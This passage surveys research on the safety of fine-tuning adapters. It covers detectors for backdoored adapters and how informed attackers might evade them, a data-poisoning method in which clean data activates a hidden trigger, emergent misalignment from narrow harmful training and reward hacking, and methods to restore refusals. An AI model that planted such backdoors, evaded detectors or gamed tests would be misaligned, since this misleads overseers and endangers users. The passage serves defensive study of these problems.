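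Testing on larger collections of adapters gives a better idea of how detectors handle unfamiliar attacks. Sun and colleagues assembled 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters, covering several base models, tasks and attack methods. Their detector, PEFTGuard, feeds an adapter's weight updates to a neural network instead of reducing them to a few statistics. It distinguished clean from backdoored adapters with 99% accuracy for classification tasks and 100% for text generation.

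In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) then tested detectors on attacks they hadn't been trained to detect. They used Llama 2 adapters from the same collection, trained each detector on one of four attacks, and tested it on the other three. PEFTGuard averaged an AUC of about 0.82 over the twelve combinations, with a low of 0.66. Their own detector, which computes spectral statistics for many separate parts of the attention layers, averaged about 0.87 but fell to 0.60 in one case.

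They also tested a five-number version of the detector from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. It scored around chance, mostly between 0.37 and 0.64, and did poorly even on attacks it was trained on. This shows that a few spectral statistics can separate one set of adapters perfectly and be nearly useless on another. It doesn't directly refute the 20-number version, because the collection includes only two of the four projections that version needs.

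### Looking for a backdoor in the model's behavior

Lelle's behavioral detector runs the model and tries to set off the backdoor. The tester prepares a list of possible trigger phrases, puts each one before a set of malicious prompts, and records its failure rate, which is how often the filter wrongly classifies the prompts as harmless.

The detector uses two numbers. The first is the average failure rate over all the phrases, which rises if many of them set off the backdoor. The second is the gap between the highest rate and the average, which is large if one phrase works much better than the rest. A clean adapter had a highest rate of 2% and an average close to zero, a gap of 2 percentage points. An adapter with a fully working backdoor had a highest rate of 100% and an average of 30%, a gap of 70 points.

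Lelle set the thresholds just high enough that none of the four clean adapters was flagged. When the test used 21 phrases, including the real trigger, either number was enough to identify all 30 backdoored adapters. This was still true after Lelle removed the trigger but kept similar phrases. After every similar phrase was removed too, 25 could be identified with one number and 26 with the other. The backdoors in the missed adapters often failed to work.

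The thresholds also transferred better than those based on weights. They correctly classified all the adapters Lelle tried on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and 1-billion-parameter Llama models, although each test included only one clean adapter.

A second trigger, made mostly of common words, was much harder to find. The backdoors worked on 67–90% of malicious prompts, but phrases unrelated to the trigger hardly ever set them off. Without a related phrase on the list, the three backdoored adapters had gaps of 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, too close to a clean adapter's 0.029 to distinguish them. Two of the three were clearly detectable from the average failure rate, and the third was right at the threshold.

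The detector would also have raised a false alarm on the same clean adapter. With the full list of phrases for this experiment, the adapter's gap was 0.031, above the threshold of 0.025. Lelle had used a shorter list to set the threshold, but a threshold based on only four clean adapters was likely to be fragile anyway.

Behavioral testing also requires the tester to recognize a bad answer. That is easy for a filter that should flag malicious prompts, but it would be much harder for an adapter that writes software, where the hidden behavior might be a subtle security flaw. Lelle studied only one classification task, so the results don't show how well the method would work on adapters that write software.

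### Informed attackers and false alarms

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume an attacker who does not try to avoid detection. They suggest that an attacker who knows how the detector works might avoid it by spreading the update more evenly, though this might weaken the backdoor. They leave resistance to such attacks as an open problem.

Sun and colleagues tested PEFTGuard against deliberate evasion, using random noise and four standard methods of making small changes that fool a classifier, and report that it held up well. But according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, PEFTGuard detected none of the backdoored adapters produced by one later attack. An attacker can also run any published detector on an adapter before uploading it, and keep making new versions until one passes.

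False alarms would be a serious problem even if attackers did not adapt. Suppose a hub has 100,000 adapters and 100 of them contain backdoors. A detector that catches all 100 but also flags 1% of the clean adapters would produce 999 false alarms, so only about one in eleven flagged adapters would have a backdoor.

The existing tests are too small to show that the false-alarm rate is even that low. A detector that raises no false alarms on 50 clean adapters could still have a true rate as high as about 6% (at 95% confidence), which would mean about 6,000 false alarms on the same hub. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean adapters without a false alarm, and they would need to be as varied as the ones people upload.

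For now, a weight-based detector makes more sense as a way to choose adapters for closer testing than as grounds for removing them. Lelle's detector takes less than a second per adapter on an ordinary processor. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) recommends a similar role for a detector of image-model adapters that produce child sexual abuse material, as one layer of moderation alongside reviewing an adapter's description and comparing images with known material. Reading the weights also makes it possible to check these adapters without generating illegal images.

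A user who suspects a backdoor can also try to remove it. Sun and colleagues tested several repair methods. The best, fine-mixing, cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 7.2% while the model remained 96% accurate on its ordinary task.

### Screening the training data instead

A company that fine-tunes models for customers can check the training data itself, for example by screening it for harmful content or by training a test model on a suspicious batch. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that the second check can also fail, because data that does almost nothing by itself can create a backdoor when someone adds clean data to it.

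Their clearest demonstration used a harmless trait. They told an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept only replies made up entirely of numbers, so the data contained no German words. Earlier work had shown that a model can pick up a trait from such data if the data came from another copy of the same model.

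The researchers used an adapter to train a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these examples, and it never answered ordinary questions in German. They repeated the training with 100,000 clean examples added, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After this training, it answered in German 72% of the time when the question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Longer training on the original 5,000 examples did not have this effect.

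Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean data helps the model learn which cue predicts the German trait. In the original examples, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so the model can associate the trait with the task instead of the name. That association has no effect on ordinary questions, which don't involve number lists. The clean examples contain the same task without the trait, which makes the name the better predictor.

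They express this in a simple statistical model, in which the trained model shows a fraction L of the original trait when the trigger appears:

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here nₚ is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q measures how similar the two tasks are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, identical tasks and 5,000 poisoned examples give an L of 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples. The formula matches the general pattern, but it doesn't explain why enough poisoned examples sometimes work without clean data.

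The effect also appeared with harmful behavior but was much weaker. The researchers trained Qwen3 on examples of gaming a test, each with an instruction that asked only for a passing grade. Under that instruction, 6.7% of the trained model's replies to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% for the original model. With clean examples mixed in, the figure was 15.7% under that instruction and 4.5% under an ordinary one. These are averages of three training runs, each measured at its worst point.

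A company could therefore test the poisoned examples separately, approve them, and still end up with a backdoored model. It would also need to test the model trained on the complete dataset, using prompts that resemble different parts of it. This attack is harder to detect than the harmless-looking examples that Wang and colleagues found weaken refusals, because a trial training run on the suspicious data would have exposed the damage in that case.

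It is unclear how often this happens outside the laboratory. Clarke and colleagues constructed the data themselves, and their language models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters. In their tests, a Gemma model learned the German backdoor through adapters of every rank from 1 to 64, so a low rank offered no protection. Removing the names from all the examples prevented the backdoor in all nine versions of the experiment they tried. They suggest that, before combining datasets, developers could remove or standardize features that reveal each example's source, but they have not tested this as a defense.

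## Can one rank-one adapter change a model's general conduct?

A single rank-1 adapter on one weight matrix can make a chat model give harmful answers on subjects the adapter's training examples never mentioned. This is a case of emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful examples leads to broadly harmful conduct. Unlike a backdoor, it needs no trigger. Several research groups have reproduced the effect, but they disagree about its cause and how well the usual tests measure it.

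### From insecure code to bad advice

Betley, Tan and colleagues first described the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer programming requests with code that contained security flaws, without mentioning the flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had asked for. The effect therefore seems to depend partly on what the examples imply about the motives behind an answer.

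The usual test has eight open-ended questions, including what the model would wish for and how to make a quick buck. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment with human values. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which keeps gibberish out of the count.

GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, but the effect was hard to study in open-weight models. The clearest case was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, whose answers were misaligned 6% of the time and coherent only 67% of the time. Later in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues replaced the training code with harmless questions paired with harmful answers about medicine, investing or extreme sports. Their models gave up to 40% misaligned answers and were coherent 99% of the time. They called these models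 "model organisms", after the species biologists study because they are easier to work with than humans.

The effect appeared in all nine Qwen, Llama and Gemma models tested, which had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. It was weaker in the Gemma models. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 9% of the time. The harm also spread beyond the training subject. After training on extreme sports, 90% of the misaligned answers were not about sport.

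The researchers then looked for the smallest change that would have this effect. They put one rank-1 adapter on one matrix in a middle layer of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The share of misaligned answers was 9.5% after training on sports advice, 16% after medical advice and 21.5% after financial advice, and more than 99.5% of answers stayed coherent.

### Why a rank-1 adapter is easy to trace

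A rank-1 adapter adds its single column, b, to the output in proportion to a·x, which measures how far the input x points along the adapter's single row, a. If a·x is 0.5 for one token and 2 for another, the adapter adds b to both, but four times as strongly for the second. The input can change the size and sign of what the adapter adds, but the addition always lies along b.

The adapter's position also makes it easier to study. Each layer of the model adds its results to a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which later layers use. Turner and colleagues chose a matrix whose output goes straight into that stream, so b is exactly what the adapter contributes. Researchers can record which tokens make a·x large, remove b, or add b to an untouched model and see whether the same behavior appears. Larger adapters can't be examined this simply. Rank-32 adapters on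 all 336 adapted matrices of the same model contain 10,752 row-column pairs, and the output of earlier pairs affects the input of later ones.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, compare the adapter to an if-then rule, in which a is the condition and b the consequence. The comparison covers only the adapter. Knowing b does not explain how the original model's later layers turn it into advice to start a pyramid scheme.

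### Is there one direction for misalignment?

Soligo and colleagues looked for a common cause of misalignment inside differently trained versions of the 14-billion-parameter model. They averaged the residual stream over a model's misaligned answers and subtracted the average over its aligned answers to get a direction. Adding such a direction to the ordinary chat model caused up to 50% of its answers to be misaligned.

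They also tried removing such directions. A model with one rank-1 adapter on each of nine layers gave misaligned answers 11.25% of the time after training on bad medical advice. Removing each layer's own direction reduced this to 0%, and removing a single direction throughout the model reduced it to 1%. Removing a direction taken from this medical model also cut misaligned answers from 20.2% to 4.5% in a model trained on extreme sports with 336 rank-32 adapters. Two different datasets and very different adapters had therefore led to partly the same internal change.

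But b, the direction that a single rank-1 adapter wrote, hardly resembled the direction the researchers had measured at the same layer. The two had a cosine similarity of 0.04, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. Soligo and colleagues found evidence for two explanations. The directions may share a small component that contributes to misalignment, since deleting the measured direction from b cut misalignment by 30%. Later layers may also turn different inputs into similar results, as the changes the two directions caused in those layers had a similarity of 0.42.

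Of the nine adapters, six seemed to contribute to misalignment in general and two to bad medical advice in particular. The researchers first inferred this from classifiers that used the adapters' strengths to sort answers, though the best classifier was right only 69% of the time. They then switched on subsets of the adapters, and the model's answers supported the same division.

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found less overlap in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They measured directions for four kinds of harmful data and corrected for the fact that a model's activations vary much more along some directions than others. The code and medical directions had a similarity of 0.27, and the other five pairs had similarities between 0.03 and 0.12. Repeated training runs on the same code data gave directions with similarities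 of 0.75 to 0.84, so random variation between runs cannot explain most of the difference between datasets.

Removing a medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, but removing the code direction did not have this effect. This conflicts with a universal switch. It may still be consistent with the successful transfer from medicine to sports, because both datasets consist of advice. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports that the weight updates from different harmful datasets also overlap. Good evidence supports some shared structure, but its extent depends on the data, the model and how researchers measure similarity.

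### Why general harm may be easier to learn

A model could in principle learn to give bad medical advice but otherwise behave normally. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) investigates why training does not usually lead to this narrow solution.

To train a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, the researchers had to add a penalty for changing its predictions on non-medical subjects. One model trained this way gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. Mixing good advice on other subjects into the training data was not enough. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. When the share was small enough to remove the broad effect, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

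The group's research update, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, compares the narrow and general solutions in a rank-1 adapter, a rank-32 adapter and a single vector added to the residual stream. In each case, the general solution had a lower loss (prediction error on the training examples) and usually needed a smaller update to reach its best result. Adding random noise to the trained parameters harmed the narrow solution more than the general one. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow models became generally misaligned again.

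It's not obvious why a model that gives bad advice about everything should predict bad medical advice better than a model that gives bad advice only about medicine. In the discussion below the update, one of the researchers suggested that the narrow model has to recognize when a question is medical, and that its occasional failures to do so add a lot to its loss. The loss for each word is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next, so the loss is high when the model is confidently wrong.

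As an invented example, suppose the general model always gives the next word a probability of 0.50, for a loss of 0.69. A narrow model gives 0.60 when it recognizes the medical context, which happens 95% of the time, and 0.01 when it doesn't. Its average probability is higher, at 0.57, but its loss is also higher, at 0.72.

A commenter objected that language models are very good at recognizing medical questions and could treat doubtful cases as medical without becoming harmful everywhere. The researcher had offered the explanation as a possibility and not tested it. Another commenter thought a change of personality is easier to learn than a conditional rule, because the model does not have to learn when to apply it.

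In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support for the general solution's advantage. They varied the training schedule to look for other solutions, but found no strong run that was better aligned in general and had a similar or lower training loss. Neither group has explained why models represent general misalignment so efficiently.

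### Does the low rank cause the broad change?

The adapter itself could cause the broad change in conduct. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (Cundy, 2025), a research post from the safety organization FAR.AI, suggests that a low-rank update has too little capacity to learn a new skill. It may instead strengthen something the model already has, such as a malicious persona that would write insecure code. Full fine-tuning would have enough capacity to learn just the coding task.

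Cundy predicted that misalignment would peak at intermediate ranks, because the smallest adapters would learn very little and the largest would behave like full fine-tuning. He tested 18 ranks from 2 to 512, three times each, on the Qwen coding model. Misalignment did peak near rank 50, but the rates were only around 2%, and most of the effect came from two of the test questions. Some misalignment also remained at high ranks, which he had not predicted. His hardware had too little memory to try full fine-tuning.

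Other experiments show that fine-tuning can cause misalignment without a low-rank constraint. When Turner and colleagues fully fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmful advice, up to 36% of its answers were misaligned. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model reached 10% after longer training. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect when they fully fine-tuned GPT-4o at OpenAI.

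Drake and Eberstadt found that rank can still matter a great deal. They trained the general-purpose 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on insecure code and measured the share of all its answers that were misaligned. The rate was 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. With full fine-tuning it was about 0.3%, a result that held in four separate runs. The rate also fell among coherent prose answers, so the decline was not just a result of the model answering more questions with code.

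The pattern did not hold for other data or smaller models. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice still made about 22% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers misaligned. With insecure code, at most about 2% of the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models' answers were misaligned at every rank.

Drake and Eberstadt combine the two explanations. They propose that bad advice is already close to broad misalignment, so a model that learns to give it tends to become broadly misaligned whatever the training method. Insecure code is further away, so a small adapter uses the malicious persona as a shortcut, while full fine-tuning can learn the coding task separately. In support, they found that moving the model toward the persona before fine-tuning would lower its loss on insecure code, but that doing so after full fine-tuning made almost no difference. However, they could not measure the distance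 between tasks well, and they can explain GPT-4o's misalignment after full fine-tuning on code only by assuming that code is closer to the persona in that model.

A better test would repeat the comparison between narrow and general solutions at every rank and with full fine-tuning, using the same model and data. If the general solution still had a lower loss with full fine-tuning, its advantage would not depend on the adapter. If the advantage shrank as the rank rose, that would support Cundy's explanation. The researchers would have to choose the learning rate separately for each method and compare models that had learned the narrow task equally well. Drake and Eberstadt's models had not learned it equally well. Their rank-1 model wrote insecure code less often than their rank-64 model, and 79% of its answers were coherent, compared with 93% for the rank-64 model.

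An adapter's nominal rank may also be a poor guide to how many directions it uses. *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* reports that single-layer adapters of rank 32 shifted the model's activations in a more consistent direction than those of rank 4.

### How robust is the effect?

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, retested the 14-billion-parameter model with rank-1 and rank-32 adapters. They trained it on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and also tried the opposite order. The first round of risky advice misaligned the model. About 40 safe examples then seemed to restore it, and further training on risky advice had little effect.

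This apparent recovery was mostly an artifact of answer length. The safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones, and after the researchers made the lengths similar, harmful data could misalign the model again. They also failed to reproduce the link Turner and colleagues had reported between a sudden turn in the adapter's direction and the start of misalignment. Some sharp turns did occur, but not reliably when the model's behavior changed.

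Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment at both ranks but conclude that it is more fragile than earlier work implied. Their strongest evidence for this concerns recovery and the internal warning sign. They also found little change on a standard set of openly harmful requests. Emergent misalignment therefore differs from the loss of refusals, because the model mainly starts giving harmful answers to harmless questions.

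Other critics object to the choice of those questions. Betley and colleagues selected the eight main ones from a larger set. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, GPT-4o's rate was 5.7%, close to the 5.2% of a jailbroken version of the same model. One critic also argued that going from bad medical advice to bad relationship advice is a small step, since both are advice. Turner and Soligo's group replied that going from recommending the wrong vitamin to suggesting that a user murder her husband is a large step.

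In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) report evidence that partly supports the critic. They crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization), trained a model on each combination and tested each model on all twelve. Misalignment spread easily between subjects but less easily between tasks. Misalignment rates were also higher on questions that left more room for a plausible harmful answer. A test made up of open-ended requests for advice will therefore show a higher rate than a more varied test, especially for models trained on bad advice.

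The scoring can also inflate the measured rate of misalignment. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on ordinary datasets and read the answers that the usual judge had marked as misaligned. Some imitated the fiction in the training data, and others were database queries. One wrongly said it was safe to put a metal rod in an electrical outlet, which they attributed to the small model's lack of knowledge. The rates fell when they told the judge what the training data contained and asked it to exclude such cases.

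A researcher replied in the comments that even one question can show the effect exists, if the question is far from the training data and the answers are clearly unrelated to that data. Comparing the rates of different models is harder. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call more broadly for stronger evidence in misalignment research, including better datasets and experiments that test causes directly.

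The largest comparison so far comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained rank-32 adapters for eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of behavior with 3,202 test items, leaving out items on the training subject. For each behavior, they calculated

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate of bad answers before training and r′ the rate after it. A rise from 50% to 60% gives a Δ of 0.2, because the model has used up a fifth of the room it had to get worse.

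Scores on the eight original questions correlated with the total amount of change at 0.84, but they poorly predicted which behaviors changed. Among pairs of adapters with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. Insecure code, the dataset that started this research, averaged 0.00 on the original questions but increased discriminatory answers. Adapters trained on the same prompts with good answers had almost no effect, so the subjects alone do not explain the harm.

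Average Δ ranged from 0.565 for a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model, which had also become less capable, to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two newest models changed least, but this is weak evidence that newer models resist emergent misalignment, because Qwen3.8 has an unusual design and the adapters did not modify an important part of 48 of its 64 layers. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once.

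### Is an adapter a fair stand-in for ordinary training?

Researchers study these adapters partly to understand unintended misalignment. The main concern is reinforcement learning, in which a model may learn to get high scores by cheating (reward hacking) and then start to misbehave in other ways. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found emergent misalignment after reinforcement learning on reasoning models, so the effect is not limited to adapters or to imitating harmful text. However, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes inconsistent misalignment in models that had learned to cheat. In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, a stronger penalty for departing from the original model was associated with less misalignment, but also with written reasoning that less often reflected what the model was doing.

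Researchers can compare the same model with and without an adapter, and a rank-1 adapter reduces the difference to a few vectors. This makes rank-1 adapters useful for studying how training on narrow examples produces broad behavior, and for checking whether a detection method works when the right answer is known.

The internal mechanism of a rank-one adapter may not carry over to other training methods. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments with insecure code, adapters of every rank moved the model's activations toward the malicious persona, while full fine-tuning moved them slightly away from it. In another experiment, they pushed a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50%, apparently because training overcompensated. A remedy suggested by studies of small adapters could therefore increase misalignment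 in a model trained differently.

The organisms are also unusually easy to detect, because almost every training example is harmful and they give openly harmful answers to simple questions. A model that became misaligned during a long period of mostly useful training might give harmful answers only in particular situations. Qureshi reports from an interview with Owain Evans, one of the original researchers, that mixing harmful seafood recipes with normal ones produced a model that generally behaved well, but not when a prompt resembled the harmful part of its training.

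The rates from adapter experiments are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary training goes wrong. A more useful test would be to apply a direction or detector developed with rank-1 adapters, without adjustment, to a model that became misaligned through reward hacking. The successful transfer from a model with nine rank-1 adapters to one with 336 larger adapters is a partial test, but both models had learned from written examples of bad advice.

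## Can an adapter add safety, or restore it after it has been lost?

Adapters can add refusals as well as remove them, and in several experiments they harmed a model's other abilities less than full fine-tuning did. Researchers have also built tools that correct an adapter after training so that the model keeps its refusals, and tools that repair models other people have fine-tuned. Repair has worked less reliably, especially on models from public hubs. All of these methods require whoever holds the weights to cooperate.

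### The safety tax

A reasoning model writes out its working at length before it answers, which makes it better at math and science. The training that teaches this habit can weaken a model's refusals, and training it to refuse again can weaken its reasoning. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, gave this second loss its name. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the idea to 2021 research on an "alignment tax" in ordinary language models. In the notation of *SAVeR²* (2026), the change in reasoning is

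Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀)

where J is the model's reasoning performance, θ₀ its weights before safety training and θ its weights afterwards. If Δ is negative, the size of the drop is the safety tax.

Huang and colleagues started with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model. It averaged 40.8% on three math and science tests and gave harmful answers to 16.7% of 1,000 harmful questions. A version trained to reason, called s1.1, averaged 63.4% on the tests but gave harmful answers 60.4% of the time. The researchers then fully fine-tuned s1.1 on 1,000 harmful questions with short refusals. Harmful answers fell to 0.8%, but the test average fell to 32.5%, below the original chat model's 40.8%.

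Training on refusals that included long reasoning lowered s1.1's reasoning scores less than training on short refusals did, but it also prevented fewer harmful answers. Afterward, s1.1 averaged 56.3% on the reasoning tests and gave harmful answers 30.8% of the time. Training on the short refusals also lowered two other reasoning models' scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, by about 15 percentage points.

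Part of the loss may come from the data. Every short refusal followed the same brief piece of reasoning, so the models may have learned to produce less reasoning on every task.

In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) used the same short refusals to compare adapters with full fine-tuning. They trained three reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, then measured safety with 310 harmful requests and reasoning with math, science and programming tests. Both methods made the models similarly safe. Full fine-tuning reduced their reasoning scores, while rank-1 adapters kept the scores close to the original level. With these adapters, the 7-billion-parameter model improved, the 8-billion model lost a little on competition math, and the 14-billion model lost a little on programming.

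The researchers tested the models after every pass through the data, so a lucky stopping point is unlikely to explain the adapters' advantage. But the results cover only plainly worded harmful requests, because the researchers did not test jailbreak prompts.

### Why a small update might do less damage

Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspected that full fine-tuning changes the weights in many directions that are unnecessary for refusal. They measured the stable rank of the weight update, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Four equal singular values give a stable rank of 4, while values of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give only 1.06 because one direction dominates. In the 14-billion-parameter model, full fine-tuning produced updates with stable ranks of about 40 to 100 in most layers. A rank-1 adapter had achieved similar safety, so much of that change was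 probably unnecessary.

They also analyzed a simplified linear model that already performs one task, such as reasoning, and then learns another, such as refusal. The two tasks depend on separate parts of the input. Full fine-tuning learns the new task perfectly but forgets the old one. With an adapter of rank r, the error on the old task is at most about

C × (r − r_new) / d

where r_new is the rank the new task requires, d is the stable rank of the old task's weights, and C is the error of a model that always predicts zero. The formula applies when r is at least r_new. Suppose refusal requires rank 1 and the adapter has rank 4. The limit is about 19% of C if d is 15.5, but only 2.5% if d is 118.5. An adapter should therefore do little damage when the new task is simple and the old ability is spread across many directions.

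Real language models are not linear, and nobody knows the true rank of reasoning or refusal. As a partial test, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model that had not learned to reason at length. They expected instruction-following to use fewer directions than reasoning does. Consistent with the explanation, adapters gave no good trade-off between safety and usefulness. But other experiments found a clear advantage for adapters in larger chat models, so the explanation is incomplete.

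### Training on refusals alone

Developers usually mix ordinary questions and answers into safety training so that the model stays helpful, and finding the right mixture takes trial and error. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, tested whether using an adapter would make the ordinary data unnecessary. They trained adapters for three chat models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe replies. For comparison, they fully fine-tuned the same models, once on these examples alone and once with 12,000 ordinary examples added.

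The table gives the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, along with accuracy on MMLU and the math test MATH-500.

| Model and training | Attack success | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 40.1% | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| Full fine-tuning, safety data only | 0.1% | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| Full fine-tuning, mixed data | 16.3% | 68.8% | 61.4% |
| Adapter, safety data only | 7.8% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
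| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 18.3% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| Full fine-tuning, safety data only | 0.1% | 9.3% | 32.6% |
| Full fine-tuning, mixed data | 15.3% | 63.4% | 42.0% |
| Adapter, safety data only | 0.5% | 53.5% | 45.6% |
| Mistral 7B, original | 56.7% | 56.8% | 10.0% |
| Full fine-tuning, safety data only | 0.0% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| Full fine-tuning, mixed data | 29.4% | 55.5% | 14.4% |
| Adapter, safety data only | 7.2% | 53.4% | 12.6% |

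Full fine-tuning on safety data alone blocked nearly every jailbreak, but two of the models then scored far below the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU. Mou and colleagues read the replies and found that the models often refused harmless requests. These refusals probably explain much of the drop, since a model that had only forgotten the answers would still score about 25%.

The adapters avoided this collapse and blocked more jailbreaks than full fine-tuning on mixed data did, although Mistral's MMLU score still fell by more than three percentage points. The training method also mattered. With direct preference optimization instead of training on example replies, attack success remained at 29.4% for Qwen, 11.2% for Llama and 40.0% for Mistral.

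Developers keep discovering new jailbreaks, so Mou and colleagues also tried adding safety in stages. They divided 15 types of jailbreak into three groups and trained on one group at a time. The success rate of attacks on Llama fell from 18.3% to 10.8%, then 5.8%, then 1.5%. Llama's MMLU score fell by less than one point over the three stages, though its rating for open-ended conversation fell from 7.43 to 7.16 out of 10. Full fine-tuning did worse, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the adapter, because full fine-tuning used preference optimization while the adapters learned from example replies.

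Mou and colleagues attribute the small losses to geometry. They found that the adapter's safety update lay mostly at right angles to the directions the original weights use, which would limit interference between the two. But being at right angles cannot be enough to make an update harmless, because the intruder dimensions that Shuttleworth and colleagues found were also unlike the original directions, and they weakened general language ability.

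### Giving a model several ways to refuse

In many chat models, one direction in the activations strongly influences whether the model refuses. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) found that six kinds of jailbreak prompt all weakened activity along this direction, by up to 83%. They compare such a model to a safety system that fails open, because one broken part lets harmful requests through. They wanted refusal to fail closed, so that the model would still refuse if one mechanism stopped working.

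The method trains the model in rounds. Each round finds a direction that controls refusal, blocks it along with the directions from earlier rounds, and trains the model to refuse anyway, so the model has to develop a new way to refuse. A second training goal keeps its answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's, so that it doesn't refuse everything.

After up to ten rounds, five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters had an average attack success rate of 1.6% across the six jailbreaks. Four other defenses averaged between 2.1% and 11.1%, but the gap between the new method and the best of them was not statistically clear. One attack, which scrambles the word order of a request, still succeeded 21.5% of the time against a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. That model also answered fewer harmless prompts that looked harmful, down from 100% of 50 prompts to 76%.

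Coalson and Hong used full fine-tuning for most of these models, then repeated the training with adapters on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Attack success and general accuracy stayed within about 0.6 percentage points of full fine-tuning. The models trained with adapters also answered more harmless prompts than the fully fine-tuned ones, 97.2% compared with 95.2% for Llama and 94.4% compared with 86.1% for Gemma. These adapters had rank 128 and about 5% as many parameters as the model, much larger than the rank-1 adapters that taught reasoning models to refuse.

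### Keeping safety during later training

A company may want to train an adapter for ordinary work without losing the chat model's refusals. Many developers publish both the base version and the chat version of a model. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, use the difference between them as a guide to what safety training changed. For each layer, they compute

V = W_chat − W_base

They then project the adapter's update ΔW onto the directions in V:

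ΔW_safe = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ ΔW

Projection keeps the part of the update that lies along those directions and discards the rest. To preserve more of what the adapter learned, the method projects a layer's update only if the original and projected versions differ enough that their cosine similarity falls below a threshold, τ.

Suppose a two-dimensional update is (3, 4) and V covers only the horizontal direction. The projection is (3, 0), and its cosine similarity with the original is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the method leaves the update unchanged. With a threshold of 0.7, it replaces the update with (3, 0), removing the vertical part whether that part weakened refusals or taught the model something useful.

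Preparing the exact projection takes about two seconds per layer. Hsu and colleagues also offer a much faster version, which multiplies ΔW by VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the overall size of V. This version is not strictly a projection, because it gives more weight to the directions that chat training changed most. It can also shrink the update as well as change its direction, so some of the protection may come from weakening the adapter.

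Hsu and colleagues trained adapters for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat on 100 harmful examples. After the fast correction, GPT-4 gave the model's replies to harmful requests an average harm score of 1.06 on the scale from 1 to 5, and the model scored 6.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality. With the exact projection, the scores were 1.18 and 5.96. When the adapters were trained on the harmless Alpaca data instead, both methods gave scores of about 1.05 and 6.3.

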